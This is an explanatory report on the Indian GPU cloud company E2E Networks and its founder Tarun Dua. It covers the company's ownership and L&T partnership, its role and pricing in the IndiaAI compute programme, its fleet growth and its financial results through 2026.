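# E2E Networks and Tarun Dua: an Indian GPU cloud company in the IndiaAI compute programme

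## What is E2E Networks, and who runs and owns it?

E2E Networks is an Indian cloud-computing company headquartered in Delhi. It rents out graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, to customers over the internet. Tarun Dua founded the company in 2009 and is its managing director and largest shareholder. The engineering group Larsen & Toubro (L&T) owns a little under a fifth of the shares. The Indian government has approved E2E as one of the suppliers to the IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises computing power for Indian AI developers. In July 2026 the company had about 5,100 GPUs in service.

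### What a GPU cloud sells

A developer who wants to build an AI model needs a lot of GPUs for weeks or months, and people who can keep them running. Buying the machines is expensive and slow. A GPU cloud company buys or leases them, connects them, writes the software customers use to start and stop them, and charges by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one GPU for one hour.

Customers rent the chips for training, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers on large amounts of data until it performs well, and for inference, which means running the finished model to answer questions or do tasks. In E2E Networks' *Transcript of Analysts/Investor Earnings Conference Call for Q1/FY27* (2026), Dua said that most of the company's volume was training, but gave no percentages. He added that customers often train during working hours and run inference on the same GPUs at night.

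Training a large model takes a cluster, a group of servers that work together on one job. Each GPU does part of a calculation, then exchanges results with the others before starting the next step, and this repeats many thousands of times. Over ordinary network links, the chips would spend much of their time waiting. InfiniBand, a type of network common in AI clusters, shortens the wait by moving data between machines quickly and with very little delay. A connected cluster of 1,024 GPUs, the size of the one E2E brought into service in the quarter to June 2026, is therefore far more useful to a model developer than the same chips scattered across several buildings.

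E2E owns no data centres. It rents floor space from data centre owners, who also supply electricity, cooling and network connections, an arrangement known as colocation. This spares E2E the cost of constructing buildings, but it needs a landlord with spare power whenever it wants to grow.

Amazon's cloud division runs its own data centres around the world, designs some of its own chips and sells hundreds of services, of which GPU rental is one. E2E also sells ordinary servers and storage, but Dua said in July that servers built on general-purpose processors (CPUs) brought in little of its revenue. On its website, in *Accelerating Global AI Innovation*, E2E Networks calls itself "India's First AI-First Hyperscaler". Hyperscaler normally means a company the size of Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and E2E, with 5,100 GPUs, is far smaller. "Neocloud", a word Dua used on the July call, describes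 E2E better. It is the industry's name for the younger cloud companies that built their business around GPUs.

Two measures come up often in this business. Utilisation is the share of available GPU capacity that is earning revenue. It matters because a GPU loses value at about the same pace whether or not anybody rents it, and the company owes rent on the building either way. Monthly recurring revenue is the company's monthly revenue run rate, which analysts use to judge growth between quarterly results.

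Indian accounts state amounts in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million). In November 2026, Yadav (2026) reported in *E2E Networks Bags ₹136 Crore International Order* that a developer of AI foundation models had ordered Rs 136 crore (1.36 billion rupees) of GPU cloud and related services from E2E for 36 months. Spread evenly over the term, the order would add just under Rs 3.8 crore to monthly recurring revenue. The Indian financial year runs from April to March and is named after the year in which it ends, so FY27 began in April 2026 and its first quarter ended that June.

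### From ordinary servers to GPUs

For its first ten years E2E was not an AI company. It sold cloud servers that businesses could rent without signing a long contract, and some of that habit survives: in July 2026 Dua still described one month as the normal term for CPU customers. (Rising hardware costs had by then led E2E to raise CPU prices, and many customers accepted terms of six months to two years to keep the old price.)

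The company went public in May 2018 through the National Stock Exchange's platform for small companies. MarketsMojo's *E2E Networks*, a stock-data page, lists an issue of 2.75 million shares that month. Dua says E2E began working with Nvidia's GPUs in 2019, about three years before ChatGPT made such chips scarce.

E2E was small but growing quickly when Larsen & Toubro (L&T) invested in late 2024. According to L&T's *Disclosure under Regulation 30* (2024), E2E's revenue had risen from Rs 51.87 crore in FY22 to Rs 94.46 crore in FY24, and it had more than 3,000 active clients. L&T also described E2E as the first company in India to offer both of Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 and H200 chips on a public cloud.

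In 2025 E2E bought the business of Jarvis Labs, a GPU cloud in Coimbatore, in southern India. E2E told the exchange it was buying assets, namely intellectual property, hardware, the domain name and the customers. By July 2026 Dua was describing Jarvis Labs as one of the company's two software platforms, alongside TIR, E2E's own software for building and running AI models. The newest product, Blaze, moves further from renting out machines. It runs open models for customers and charges by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. Screener's *E2E Networks Ltd*, a page that collects company announcements, lists its launch on 2 November 2026.

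E2E has also set up subsidiaries. One, in the US state of Delaware, sells to customers abroad, who Dua said brought in about 37% of revenue by mid-2026. The purpose of another, SovCloud, is less clear. Early in the July call, Dua said it was meant to hold and contract large CPU clusters. He later called it a subsidiary for building infrastructure, and when an analyst asked how it would raise money, he said it was "very early days".

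Two changes to the shares in 2026 can mislead anyone who looks at a price chart. The less important one is a second listing, on BSE, the Mumbai exchange. E2E Networks' *Integrated Filing* (2026) for the year to March has only zeros in the BSE code field, while the company's *Integrated Filing* (2026) for the June quarter gives an actual code, so the listing took effect between the two filings.

The other is a share split. According to the National Stock Exchange of India's *Face Value Split* (2026), the face value of each share went from Rs 10 to Re 1 on 5 June 2026, so each old share became ten new ones. The share price therefore fell by about 90% that day, but shareholders lost nothing. Share prices from before the split need to be divided by ten to compare them with current prices. For example, the Rs 3,622.25 that L&T paid per share in 2024 is equivalent to about Rs 362 after the split.

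### Who runs it

Dua trained as a computer engineer at what is now the National Institute of Technology in Kurukshetra, north of Delhi. According to the company's biography of him, E2E Networks' *Tarun Dua*, he lectured early in his career at JMIT Radaur, an engineering college, then worked on system architecture, software and data-centre operations at Yahoo, Nanocast R&D, GlobalLogic and ValueFirst. He has sat on E2E Networks' board since August 2009 and now chairs the board committee that deals with borrowing. His current term as managing director runs to January 2031, according to E2E Networks' *Submission of Notice of 17th Annual General Meeting* (2026).

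Two other executives sit on the board. Srishti Baweja, a chartered accountant and a director since 2018, oversees compliance, finance and human resources, and chairs the risk committee. Megha Raheja, also a chartered accountant, joined the board in December 2024, when she was chief financial officer, and still oversees accounting, tax, treasury and budgeting. Nitin Jain has since taken over as chief financial officer and presented the results with Dua in July 2026. All three executive directors belong to the promoter group, the Indian legal term for a company's founders and the people connected with them, and E2E discloses family ties among them. This matters to outside investors because it leaves the independent directors and L&T's two nominees to check management.

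Below the board, E2E Networks' *Meet The Team*, which dates from before the autumn of 2026, lists Mohammed Imran as chief technology officer, Kesava Reddy as chief revenue officer, Bakshish Dutta as chief business officer and Himank Saini Sadh as head of delivery. The company secretary, Ronit Gaba, signs the stock-exchange filings. E2E Networks (2026) told the exchange in April about Alok Ohrie, a former head of Dell Technologies in India, whom its website lists as strategic adviser.

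Technuter's *E2E Networks appoints Abhishek Shindadkar as Head, Founder's Office* (2026), published on 5 October, reports that the company's most recent appointee will handle capital strategy for its next phase of growth and GPU expansion. An analyst of the same name, from the financial firm InCred Capital, asked Dua on the July call how long the strong results could last and whether customers were starting to commit for longer periods.

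E2E's executive pay is modest relative to the sums the company now handles, but the Rs 3.2 crore it paid its three executive directors exceeded the legal limit. Indian law ties directors' pay to profits, and E2E made a loss in FY26, which it attributed to depreciation. In September 2026 it asked shareholders to let the directors keep the money. At the same meeting it proposed doubling the ceiling on Dua's pay from Rs 1.25 crore to Rs 2.5 crore a year. His shares matter far more to him than either figure, because a one-rupee move in the share price changes the value of his holding by about Rs 7.5 crore.

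### Who owns it

Dua holds 74,647,790 shares, or 36.31% of the company, according to *Shareholding Pattern*, a table of holdings after the split from the stockbroker Vogue Commercial. Baweja holds 147,540, less than a tenth of a percent, and the promoter group as a whole holds 37.90%. Before the split Dua had 7,464,779 shares, which Emkay Global, another broker, put at 37.38%. He now has exactly ten times as many shares, but his percentage fell because the company issued new shares to other people, probably mostly in the sale to institutional investors that E2E announced that February in *Qualified institutions placement of equity shares* (2026).

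L&T is the other large owner. On 5 November 2024 it agreed to buy up to 21% of E2E. It would pay the company Rs 1,079.27 crore for new shares amounting to a 15% stake, and pay Dua Rs 327.75 crore for a further 6%, at Rs 2,750 a share, which was less than it would pay for the new shares. E2E could spend only the first sum on GPUs, and that sum was more than eleven times the company's revenue in its last full financial year.

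E2E issued the new shares on 4 December 2024, according to its *Outcome of the Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2024). L&T and Dua cut the second part of the deal, his sale of shares, from 6% to 2.98%, as L&T disclosed on 15 May 2025 in Larsen & Toubro's *Update on acquisition of stake in E2E Networks Limited* (2025). With some purchases on the open market, L&T then held 18.99%. By September 2026 its stake was 18.45%. Judging by the arithmetic, the fall again probably came from new shares issued to others, not from a sale by L&T.

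The deal gave L&T the right to nominate two directors. It chose Seema Ambastha, who runs its data-centre business, and Prashant Jain, who heads its corporate centre. E2E also rewrote its articles of association to protect L&T as a minority shareholder and to include the limits on share transfers that L&T had agreed with Dua and Baweja. L&T stated in 2024 that it would not acquire control, and its voting power is consistent with that. Major decisions in an Indian company, such as a new share issue or a higher borrowing limit, need three votes in favour for each vote against. Dua can block these decisions alone. L&T could do so only if holders of less than about 74% of the shares vote, though its protective rights may give it influence beyond its votes.

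### L&T as landlord, customer and joint seller

Asked by an investor on the July call about the finances of the L&T partnership, Dua said that E2E buys data-centre capacity from L&T, L&T buys E2E's cloud services, and the two companies offer E2E's platform to customers together. If L&T builds its own computing capacity, E2E may take some of that too. The companies signed a memorandum on GPU capacity in February 2026, but it depended on final agreements (E2E Networks, 2026). Dua said all these dealings are "at arm's length", meaning on the terms unrelated companies would agree.

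Shareholders approved three contracts in November 2024, each with a yearly limit.

| Contract | Who pays | Limit per year | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation | E2E pays L&T | Rs 30 crore | 10 years |
| Reselling | L&T pays E2E | Rs 35 crore | 3 years |
| Software licence | L&T pays E2E | Rs 30 crore | 5 years |

E2E Networks paid L&T Rs 13.42 crore under the colocation contract in FY26 and Rs 7.55 crore in the next quarter. At that pace, payments would reach the contract's limit within the year. In September 2026 E2E asked shareholders to raise the limit to Rs 100 crore, about 41% of its FY26 revenue. It had not held a bidding process or obtained an outside valuation, on the ground that it was raising the limit on an existing contract.

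L&T has a conflict of interest here. If E2E pays a rupee too much in rent, L&T receives the whole rupee and bears about 18 paise of the cost through its shares. Dua has the opposite interest, since he bears 36 paise and receives nothing, and L&T could not vote on the increase. Both facts help protect E2E, but its bargaining position is still weaker than a new tenant's would be, because it needs power and space quickly, its equipment is already in L&T's halls, and moving a running cluster is slow and expensive.

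## How does the IndiaAI compute programme work, and what has E2E supplied to it?

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024, with a budget of Rs 10,372 crore. One of the mission's aims was to give Indian developers access to at least 10,000 GPUs. The government approves private companies (officials call this empanelment) to rent out their GPUs at fixed prices, and pays part of the bill when a developer uses them. It did not set out to buy the chips itself. IndiaAI, an office under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), runs the programme.

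### From tender to GPU

IndiaAI published its request for empanelment on 16 August 2024, and 19 companies had bid by the extended deadline of 28 November. IndiaAI opened the price bids only of companies that passed a technical review. According to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), 13 bidders presented to the technical committee and ten passed, including E2E. Officials opened their price bids on 22 January 2025.

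The companies bid separately for each type of chip and for hourly, one-month, six-month and one-year rentals. The lowest bid became the L1 rate. The company that made it joined the list of suppliers first, and others offering that chip could join if they agreed to charge the same. So a company could bid high, see the winning price, and then decide whether to match it.

The ten companies offered 18,693 GPUs and had already installed 14,461 of them, according to MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025). Six weeks later, MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025) reported that 14,517 were on offer at L1 (lowest-bid) rates. The owners of the other 4,000 or so had probably not agreed to match those rates. Approval lasts 36 months, and the two sides can extend it by 12. New suppliers can apply every quarter, but only at or below the existing L1 rate.

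Start-ups, small businesses, researchers, students and government bodies can apply for computing time through an online portal. IndiaAI pays up to 40% of the cost for applicants it finds eligible. If an H100 costs Rs 130 an hour, the user pays as little as Rs 78 and the supplier still receives Rs 130. The government funds this subsidy, while the supplier bears the cost of a low L1 rate.

Companies that wanted to build large AI models applied through a separate call for proposals. It offered grants and computing credits, which the government would release as developers met milestones. In some cases it also offered investment in return for shares. These developers may therefore pay much less than 60% of the cost.

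After IndiaAI approves a large project, it issues an allocation, an order that assigns a supplier's GPUs to a named developer for a set period. The suppliers all charge the same price, so availability probably decides which one gets the order. Both of E2E's large allocations required a single InfiniBand network linking the whole cluster, which a company still waiting for its chips could not have provided.

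On E2E's January 2026 earnings call, Dua said that IndiaAI's latest documents had moved suppliers from quarterly to monthly payment (E2E Networks, 2026). E2E was still working out how the change would apply to its own orders.

### What E2E offered, and at what price

E2E committed about 1,256 GPUs to the programme: 700 H100s, 256 H200s, and 100 each of three less powerful Nvidia chips, the A100, L40S and L4. These figures come from Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*. E2E also told Inc42 that it was the only supplier to have everything ready on the first day. By mid-2025, Yotta and NxtGen had installed about half of what they had promised, and Jio Platforms and CtrlS had installed nothing.

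E2E bid the lowest price for several chips at every rental length. The table gives MeitY's figures in rupees per GPU-hour, dividing the price of each multi-GPU server by the number of GPUs in it. SXM is the version of an Nvidia chip made for servers in which several GPUs work closely together.

| Chip | Lowest bidder | By the hour | 1 month | 12 months | "Market price", 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
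| H100 SXM, single | E2E | 170 | 149 | 130 | 353 |
| A100 80 GB, single | E2E | 151 | 99 | 90 | 123 |
| A100 40 GB, single | E2E | 136 | 89 | 81 | 92 |
| L40S, four per server | E2E | 85 | 55 | 50 | 281 |
| L4, single | E2E | 50 | 30 | 25 | 175 |
| H200 SXM, eight per server | NxtGen | 141 | 138 | 98 | 629 |

E2E also bid zero for moving data out of its cloud, against a market price of Rs 14.82 per gigabyte.

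The H200 row matters most because E2E later supplied more than a thousand of these chips to a single customer. NxtGen's bid made the H200 about 25% cheaper than the H100 on a one-year rental, even though the H200 has more memory. Any other company that wanted to supply H200s then had to accept that price.

The last column may be unreliable. For a server with eight H100s, MeitY used a market price of Rs 10,265 an hour, or Rs 1,283 per chip, more than three times its market price for a single H100. It used that price to calculate a 90% discount for E2E's eight-GPU servers. The discount on a single H100 was 63%, and MeitY put the average across all chips at 42%.

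Blackwell prices from later rounds are harder to find. Sahi's *E2E Networks Targets AI Super Cycle Capacity Expansion*, an article on an investing site, gives Rs 251.10 an hour for a B200 on a 12-month reservation. In January 2026 Dua put the international price at $3 to $4 an hour for longer contracts, and said that 1,024 B200s could bring in Rs 245 to 250 crore a year at a "bottom price". That is Rs 273 to 279 an hour per chip if the chips are never idle. If Sahi's figure is right, the programme's price for a B200 was about a tenth below the lowest price E2E expected to get elsewhere. That gap is much smaller than the official discounts of 2025.

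### The Gan AI and Gnani AI orders

E2E's two known large allocations went to Gan AI and Gnani AI, which are separate companies despite their similar names. Both were among the first four developers that the government chose in 2025 to build Indian AI models.

The Gan AI order came first. IIFL's *E2E Networks Wins ₹88 Crore GPU Infrastructure Contract from IndiaAI* (2025) reported that E2E would provide 1,024 H200s, in 128 servers of eight, for 12 months at Rs 88.02 crore. NxtGen's winning (L1) bid for such a server was Rs 785 an hour, which comes to the same total for 128 servers over the 8,760 hours in a year. E2E was therefore renting out its H200s at the price a competitor had set, about Rs 98 per GPU-hour. The totals match without adding tax, so the order includes none unless the L1 rate already did.

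The Gnani AI order followed within days. JM Financial Services (2025) put it at 12,994,560 GPU-hours over 360 days on a mix of H100s and H200s, worth about Rs 177 crore. That equals 1,504 GPUs running day and night, at about Rs 136 per GPU-hour.

No mixture of H100s at Rs 130 and H200s at Rs 98 can average Rs 136. The most likely explanation is that the total includes India's 18% goods and services tax on cloud services. Without the tax, the average would be about Rs 115, which at the one-year rates implies about 800 H100s, though E2E had committed 700. IndiaAI may instead have applied the higher six-month rates, because 360 days is just short of a year, but then about 1,300 of the 1,504 chips would have to be H100s. The total may also include storage or other services.

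Together the orders called for 2,528 GPUs, twice what E2E had originally committed and about 65% of the roughly 3,900 it then had. At face value they were worth about Rs 22 crore a month. If the Gnani figure includes tax, E2E's revenue from them would be just under Rs 20 crore a month. Dua's November 2025 estimate of "about Rs.20 crores plus" (transcript, E2E Networks, 2025) is consistent with either figure. Both are higher than E2E's total monthly revenue at the time, which averaged less than Rs 15 crore in the quarter to September.

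At the time of the order, Gnani AI planned to use its share to build a voice model with 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. siliconindia's *E2E Networks Bags Rs 177 Crore GPU Allocation Order* described the goal as real-time speech processing in several languages.

In January 2026 Dua expected most of E2E's new Blackwell chips to go to the programme. By April E2E had not signed a customer for them. In July the chips were already earning revenue, but Dua would not say whether IndiaAI would take them. On 31 August E2E Networks (2026) announced a binding term sheet worth about Rs 1,000 crore with an unnamed "Sovereign AI Company". It is unclear whether IndiaAI is paying for any of it.

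### The wait for the orders to start

At the end of August 2025, IndiaAI wanted the Gan AI allocation made immediately, but in November E2E was still discussing with IndiaAI and the two developers how to begin. On 4 December, E2E Networks told the stock exchange in its *Status Update of Order Received from IndiaAI Mission* (2025) that work on the Gnani order had begun and that it expected the whole allocation to be live by mid-January. In mid-January, Dua said that most of the programme's workloads would be live around the end of the month.

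A shortage of chips did not cause the delay. E2E's newest cluster, in Chennai, had gone live on 1 August, and Dua told analysts in November that all of the company's capacity was online and available.

An analyst asked on that call why monthly revenue had hardly grown since June. Dua answered that E2E had been clearing out longer-term users, or turning them away, to keep GPUs free for the programme. He called it "a holding pattern", in which E2E rented out what it could for short periods while it waited for IndiaAI's developers to be ready.

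Utilisation was only 35 to 40% in the quarter to September. The programme was not solely responsible, since the orders arrived about a month before the quarter ended and the Chennai cluster had been running for only two months of it. Short rentals then took up much of the unused capacity. Utilisation reached 60 to 65% by the end of December, although Dua described IndiaAI's contribution to that quarter's revenue as "muted".

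Each month of delay still postponed about as much revenue as E2E was then earning in six weeks. E2E could bill for the full term once a developer started, but its chips were losing value in the meantime, and it had sent away customers who wanted to stay longer.

### How much of E2E's revenue comes from IndiaAI?

Even after the orders started, the developers did not use all the computing capacity allocated to them. On the April 2026 call, whose transcript E2E Networks filed, an analyst pointed out that nearly all of E2E's Hopper chips were supposed to be in use for IndiaAI. Dua replied that E2E had supplied as much as the developers needed, had not insisted that they take more, and was happy to sell the rest to other customers. He said all government business had brought in no more than 35 to 40% of revenue between January and March.

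In July the same analyst recalled IndiaAI's share as about 40% and asked what it was now. Dua answered "about 20%, 21%", according to the transcript from E2E Networks (2026). He was most likely talking about April to June, the quarter under discussion. But he may have meant January to March, because he said "the previous quarter" and the 37% he gave for international customers was the top of the range his chief financial officer had given for those months. The earlier figure covered all government customers, of whom IndiaAI is only one.

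If he did mean April to June, E2E earned Rs 31 to 33 crore from the programme that quarter. It had earned at most Rs 33 to 38 crore from all government business in the quarter before, so IndiaAI's share fell mainly because the rest of E2E's business roughly doubled. Two fully used allocations should have produced about Rs 60 crore a quarter, so Gan AI and Gnani AI were apparently using around half of their allocations.

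### Is the low price good for suppliers?

Whether the programme's work is worthwhile for a supplier depends largely on whether it has idle machines, since most of its costs continue either way. At the L1 rate, one H200 brings in about Rs 8.6 lakh a year. This is low compared with the official market price, but in the autumn of 2025 well over half of E2E's capacity was earning nothing, and the programme offered to take most of the fleet for a year. The programme could also lead to better-paid work afterwards. Dua thought it "very, very likely" that developers who trained their models on E2E's chips would run them there too, and said some already did.

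Because one company's bid sets the price for everybody, a bidder with a handful of H200s can quote a very low rate at little risk, and a company with a thousand of them has to match it or stay out. Later bids can only equal or undercut the existing rate, so the L1 rate cannot rise with the market. In April 2026 an analyst said that short-term prices for H100s had risen by 25 to 30%, and Dua agreed that E2E was seeing this. In March 2026, E2E's whole business earned roughly Rs 160 for every GPU-hour in use. This figure somewhat overstates its GPU prices because it includes revenue from CPUs and storage, but it is still far above Rs 98.

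Suppliers also bear the risk of low demand, because approval does not guarantee orders. Even when E2E received an allocation, it had no guarantee that use would start promptly or reach full capacity. When an analyst suggested in November 2025 that the price of the new orders looked low, Dua said he could judge the margin only after E2E had carried them out.

The deal was probably good for E2E when it signed, but six months later GPUs had become scarce and the deal was probably a poor one. By then the developers' slow uptake may have helped E2E, because it could charge other customers more to rent the chips the developers did not need.

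### The changes of October 2026

Other suppliers also faced slow uptake. In Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), published on 12 October, a senior official said there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government was therefore likely to encourage its suppliers, by then 14 companies, to sell computing power to customers worldwide at commercial rates. The suppliers had asked for this so they could stay profitable until Indian demand grew.

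This changes little for E2E. It was already earning more than a third of its revenue abroad, and Dua had said in April that the company sold whatever the programme left unused.

The other, much bigger change is that in the latest round, for 10,000 more GPUs, the government will buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and then allocate it to start-ups, researchers and others as they apply. Until now, a supplier has had to keep its machines free with no guarantee that the developer would use them. Under the new terms, the government would pay for the time first and bear the cost if nobody used it. E2E writes off its GPUs over six years, so a winning bidder could borrow against income covering most of that period. A price fixed for five years would protect the supplier if rents fell, but the supplier would miss out on any rise like the one in early 2026.

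Renting 10,000 GPUs for five years would cost about Rs 5,000 crore at the average L1 rate so far, Rs 115 per GPU-hour. That is nearly half of the IndiaAI Mission's original budget. If they were all B200s at the price Sahi reported, the cost would be about Rs 11,000 crore, more than the entire budget. Dua had told analysts in January that he regarded that budget as only "an initial allocation".

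## How did E2E's GPU fleet grow, and does it pay?

E2E had between 700 and 1,000 Hopper chips around the start of 2025 and about 5,100 GPUs of all kinds by June 2026. It lost money while much of that fleet stood idle, and has made a profit in every quarter since January 2026, when customers began renting most of it.

### The fleet

| Date | Hopper (H100, H200) | B200 | Other GPUs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
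| Around January 2025 | 700 to 1,000 | 0 | not known | not known |
| April 2025 | not known | 0 | not known | about 3,700 |
| Mid-2025 | about 3,000 | 0 | about 900 | about 3,900 |
| June 2026 | nearly 3,000 | 1,024 | about 1,100 | about 5,100 |
| September 2026 | nearly 3,000 | 1,024 | about 1,100 | about 5,100 |

The mid-2025 figures come from Quartr's *E2E Networks (E2E) Q1 25/26 earnings summary* (2026), a machine-written digest of company documents. The June 2026 figures come from Quartr's *E2E Networks (E2E) Q1 26/27 earnings summary* (2026). Most of the growth came in early 2025, soon after Larsen & Toubro's money arrived. About 2,300 of the mid-2025 Hoppers were H200s. Some of these chips brought in no revenue until the Chennai cluster opened in August 2025.

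E2E's management expected to deploy another 1,024 B200s between October and December 2026, according to Quartr's *E2E Networks Q2 26/27 earnings summary* (2026). In November, Hart reported in *E2E Networks Launches Blaze AI Inference Service* (2026) that E2E was also integrating 5.4 megawatts of B300s, a more powerful Blackwell chip. A server with eight B300s draws roughly 14 to 15 kilowatts, so 5.4 megawatts can power at most about 3,000 B300s. That many would increase the present fleet by more than half.

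It was not always clear whether all 3,900 were GPUs. In April 2026 an analyst asked about utilisation on a base of 3,900, and Dua said the figure covered "CPU, GPU, storage, all capacities put together". Three months later, E2E's presentation showed 3,900 and 5,100 on a chart of GPUs. On the July call, recorded in E2E Networks' *Q1 FY27 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Ashish Golechha of the investment firm Bee Ventures asked about the difference. Nitin Jain, the chief financial officer, replied that 5,100 GPUs were then live, but did not explain the 3,900.

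The 3,900 chips were most likely all GPUs, and Dua was probably describing the utilisation figure in April. The chip types for mid-2025 add up to 3,900 without any CPUs. The stock-analysis site Multibagg also reports that E2E's spring presentation gave a total of around 5,050, which is 3,900 plus the 1,024 B200s and 128 RTX 6000 Pros (a smaller Blackwell chip) that E2E was then installing.

### What a batch of B200s costs

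In E2E Networks' *Q3 FY '26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Jain put the cost of the first 1,024 B200s at Rs 600 to 650 crore, or about Rs 60 lakh per chip. E2E spreads this cost over six years in its accounts as depreciation. The profit figure management quotes most often is EBITDA, or earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. It leaves out the cost of the chips, E2E's largest cost, so a GPU company can report a high EBITDA and still lose money.

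Depreciation on one batch comes to Rs 100 to 108 crore a year. Its 1,024 chips provide about 9 million GPU-hours a year, so the hardware costs Rs 112 to 121 per GPU-hour if customers rent every chip all the time. When chips stand idle, the cost per hour sold rises. The revenue column below uses Dua's January estimate of what the batch would earn at a "bottom price".

| Utilisation | Hardware cost per GPU-hour sold | Yearly revenue at the bottom price |
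|---|---|---|
| 100% | Rs 112 to 121 | Rs 245 to 250 crore |
| 80% | Rs 139 to 151 | Rs 196 to 200 crore |
| 60% | Rs 186 to 201 | Rs 147 to 150 crore |
| 40% | Rs 279 to 302 | Rs 98 to 100 crore |

At 40% utilisation, the batch's revenue would not cover its depreciation, let alone power, floor space and interest. Jain expected an EBITDA margin of 75 to 80% on the new chips, which implies running costs of roughly Rs 50 to 60 crore a year. With those costs included, E2E has to rent out 60 to 70% of the hours at the lowest price to break even before interest.

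### From loss to profit

The whole company's results follow the same pattern. Amounts are in crore rupees.

| Quarter | Revenue | EBITDA margin | Net profit | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 (Q1 FY26) | 36.1 | 29% | −2.8 | 50 to 60% |
| July to September 2025 (Q2 FY26) | 43.8 | 41% | −13.5 | 35 to 40% |
| October to December 2025 (Q3 FY26) | 70.0 | 57% | −5.7 | 60 to 65% at the end |
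| January to March 2026 (Q4 FY26) | 95.6 | 61% | 6.4 | about 80% in March |
| April to June 2026 (Q1 FY27) | 156.8 | 75% | 43.9 | not given |
| July to September 2026 (Q2 FY27) | 223.8 | 77% | 72.7 | not given |

Most of these figures come from management. The first-quarter utilisation figure is less certain because it comes from *India's GPU Gladiator*, a post on an investor's blog, karanshah137. The latest results are from Free Press Journal's *E2E Networks Q2 FY27 revenue jumps to ₹2,238 Mn*.

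In the quarter to September 2025, when E2E was reserving chips for IndiaAI's developers, its revenue barely exceeded its depreciation of about Rs 42 crore, leaving far too little to cover staff, power and rent. In FY26, it lost Rs 15.6 crore on revenue of Rs 245.6 crore.

Then customers filled the fleet. EBITDA was Rs 113 crore higher in the July to September 2026 quarter than in the January to March quarter, while depreciation and interest, net of other income, rose by only about Rs 25 crore.

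Prices probably helped too. Monthly revenue rose from Rs 37.4 crore in March to Rs 71.8 crore in June. At the lowest price, the new B200s would have added about Rs 20 crore a month, and renting out every idle machine in the older fleet would have added about Rs 9 crore. With March's revenue, that makes about Rs 67 crore, so E2E was probably charging more than the lowest price for the B200s, or more for its older chips. Dua said in July that prices had made only a "very moderate" difference, which fits the remaining gap of about Rs 5 crore.

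E2E's reported growth of 411% over the year to September overstates its recent growth. Average monthly revenue between July and September was Rs 74.6 crore, only about 4% more than in June. Quarterly revenue rose 43% mainly because the B200s, which came into service in mid-May, brought in revenue for the full quarter. E2E has few idle chips left to rent, and Dua told analysts in July that most further growth would have to come from new chips.

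E2E's debt is small relative to its current earnings. To buy the B200s, it arranged a Rs 450 crore loan facility, with Axis Bank and HDFC Bank among the lenders, and paid the rest from earlier share sales and its own income. By July 2026 it owed about Rs 450 crore, or around eight months of EBITDA at the July-to-September rate. Jain said the loan would grow with the next 1,024 B200s but would not say by how much. In April Dua had also discussed "asset-light" arrangements, in which a partner or private lender would pay for GPUs that E2E runs.

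### Targets and results

E2E met its main revenue target. According to the same investor's blog, management was aiming in mid-2025 for monthly revenue of Rs 32 to 38 crore by March 2026. Dua gave a slightly higher range, Rs 35 to 40 crore, in E2E Networks' *Q2 & H1 FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2025). Management reported March revenue of Rs 37.4 crore, within both ranges, in E2E Networks' *Q4 & FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). Revenue rose late, after averaging about Rs 29 crore in January and February. Dua had hoped the IndiaAI orders would get the company to the target range well before March.

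E2E met the target, but its returns were still poor. In January, Debashish Mazumdar of Svan Investments had suggested to Dua that revenue of Rs 35 to 40 crore a month would not justify the depreciation on the fleet. Dua replied that "the math definitely works out for us" and referred Mazumdar to Jain. Mazumdar's doubt was reasonable, because in the quarter when E2E met the target, its net profit was Rs 6.4 crore, on equipment for which it had paid about Rs 1,100 crore. Returns improved only after March, when demand was stronger and the B200s came online.

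E2E has been much less reliable about delivery dates. In November 2025 Dua said E2E was about to order 2,048 B200s and might double that before March. Half of the 2,048 arrived in January, and he hoped to have them running by the end of March, but they started in mid-May. Dua blamed global supply chains and said a single missing component could hold up a whole deployment. The six-week delay cost about Rs 30 crore of revenue at the lowest price.

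In both April and July, Dua said the other 1,024 GPUs were a couple of months away, but E2E still had not deployed them in October. Management told analysts that deploying GPUs typically took three to six months from the order, but about eleven months had already passed since Dua described this batch as "under process".

Dua has since given investors fewer specific targets. He set a minimum of about 6,000 GPUs by March 2027, which E2E will reach if the delayed B200s arrive, but he has declined to forecast revenue.

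### Who rents the chips now?

The largest known customer is the Indian "sovereign AI company" behind the Rs 1,000 crore term sheet of August 2026. According to Business Standard's *E2E Networks rises after signing Rs 1,000 crore AI infrastructure term sheet* (2026), the arrangement runs through June 2029 and moves the Blackwell chips deployed in May from pay-as-you-go to a long-term commitment. E2E was already renting out these chips, so much of the revenue is not new, but the commitment makes it more certain to continue.

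The contract's price also appears to be good. Spread over the 34 months from September 2026, Rs 1,000 crore is about Rs 29 crore a month. If that pays for exactly 1,024 B200s, the price is about Rs 390 per GPU-hour, roughly 40% above Dua's lowest price and well above the Rs 251 that Sahi reported for the IndiaAI programme. The actual hourly price may be lower, because the total includes "allied services" and could include other Blackwell chips. But if those assumptions are right, the contract will bring in over Rs 800 crore after running costs, enough to recover more than the full cost of the B200s by the time they are three years old.

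In November, Yadav reported a smaller order, worth Rs 136 crore ($14.63 million) over three years, from an unnamed foreign model developer. At the lowest price, that would rent about 190 B200s for the full term. E2E did not disclose which chips the customer would use or how profitable it expected the order to be.

Blaze, the pay-per-token service, offers open models such as DeepSeek, Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron without requiring customers to reserve a GPU. Customers who rent GPUs by the hour pay for idle time, but with Blaze, E2E bears that cost. E2E can earn more than the hourly rent if each GPU processes enough tokens.

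Much of Blaze's software therefore exists to keep the chips busy. It processes many customers' requests in batches, adding new requests as each answer finishes. It also processes prompts and generates answers separately, because the two tasks place different demands on the hardware. When a customer continues a conversation, Blaze tries to send the new message to a machine that still has the model's work on the earlier messages, so the model doesn't have to process them again.

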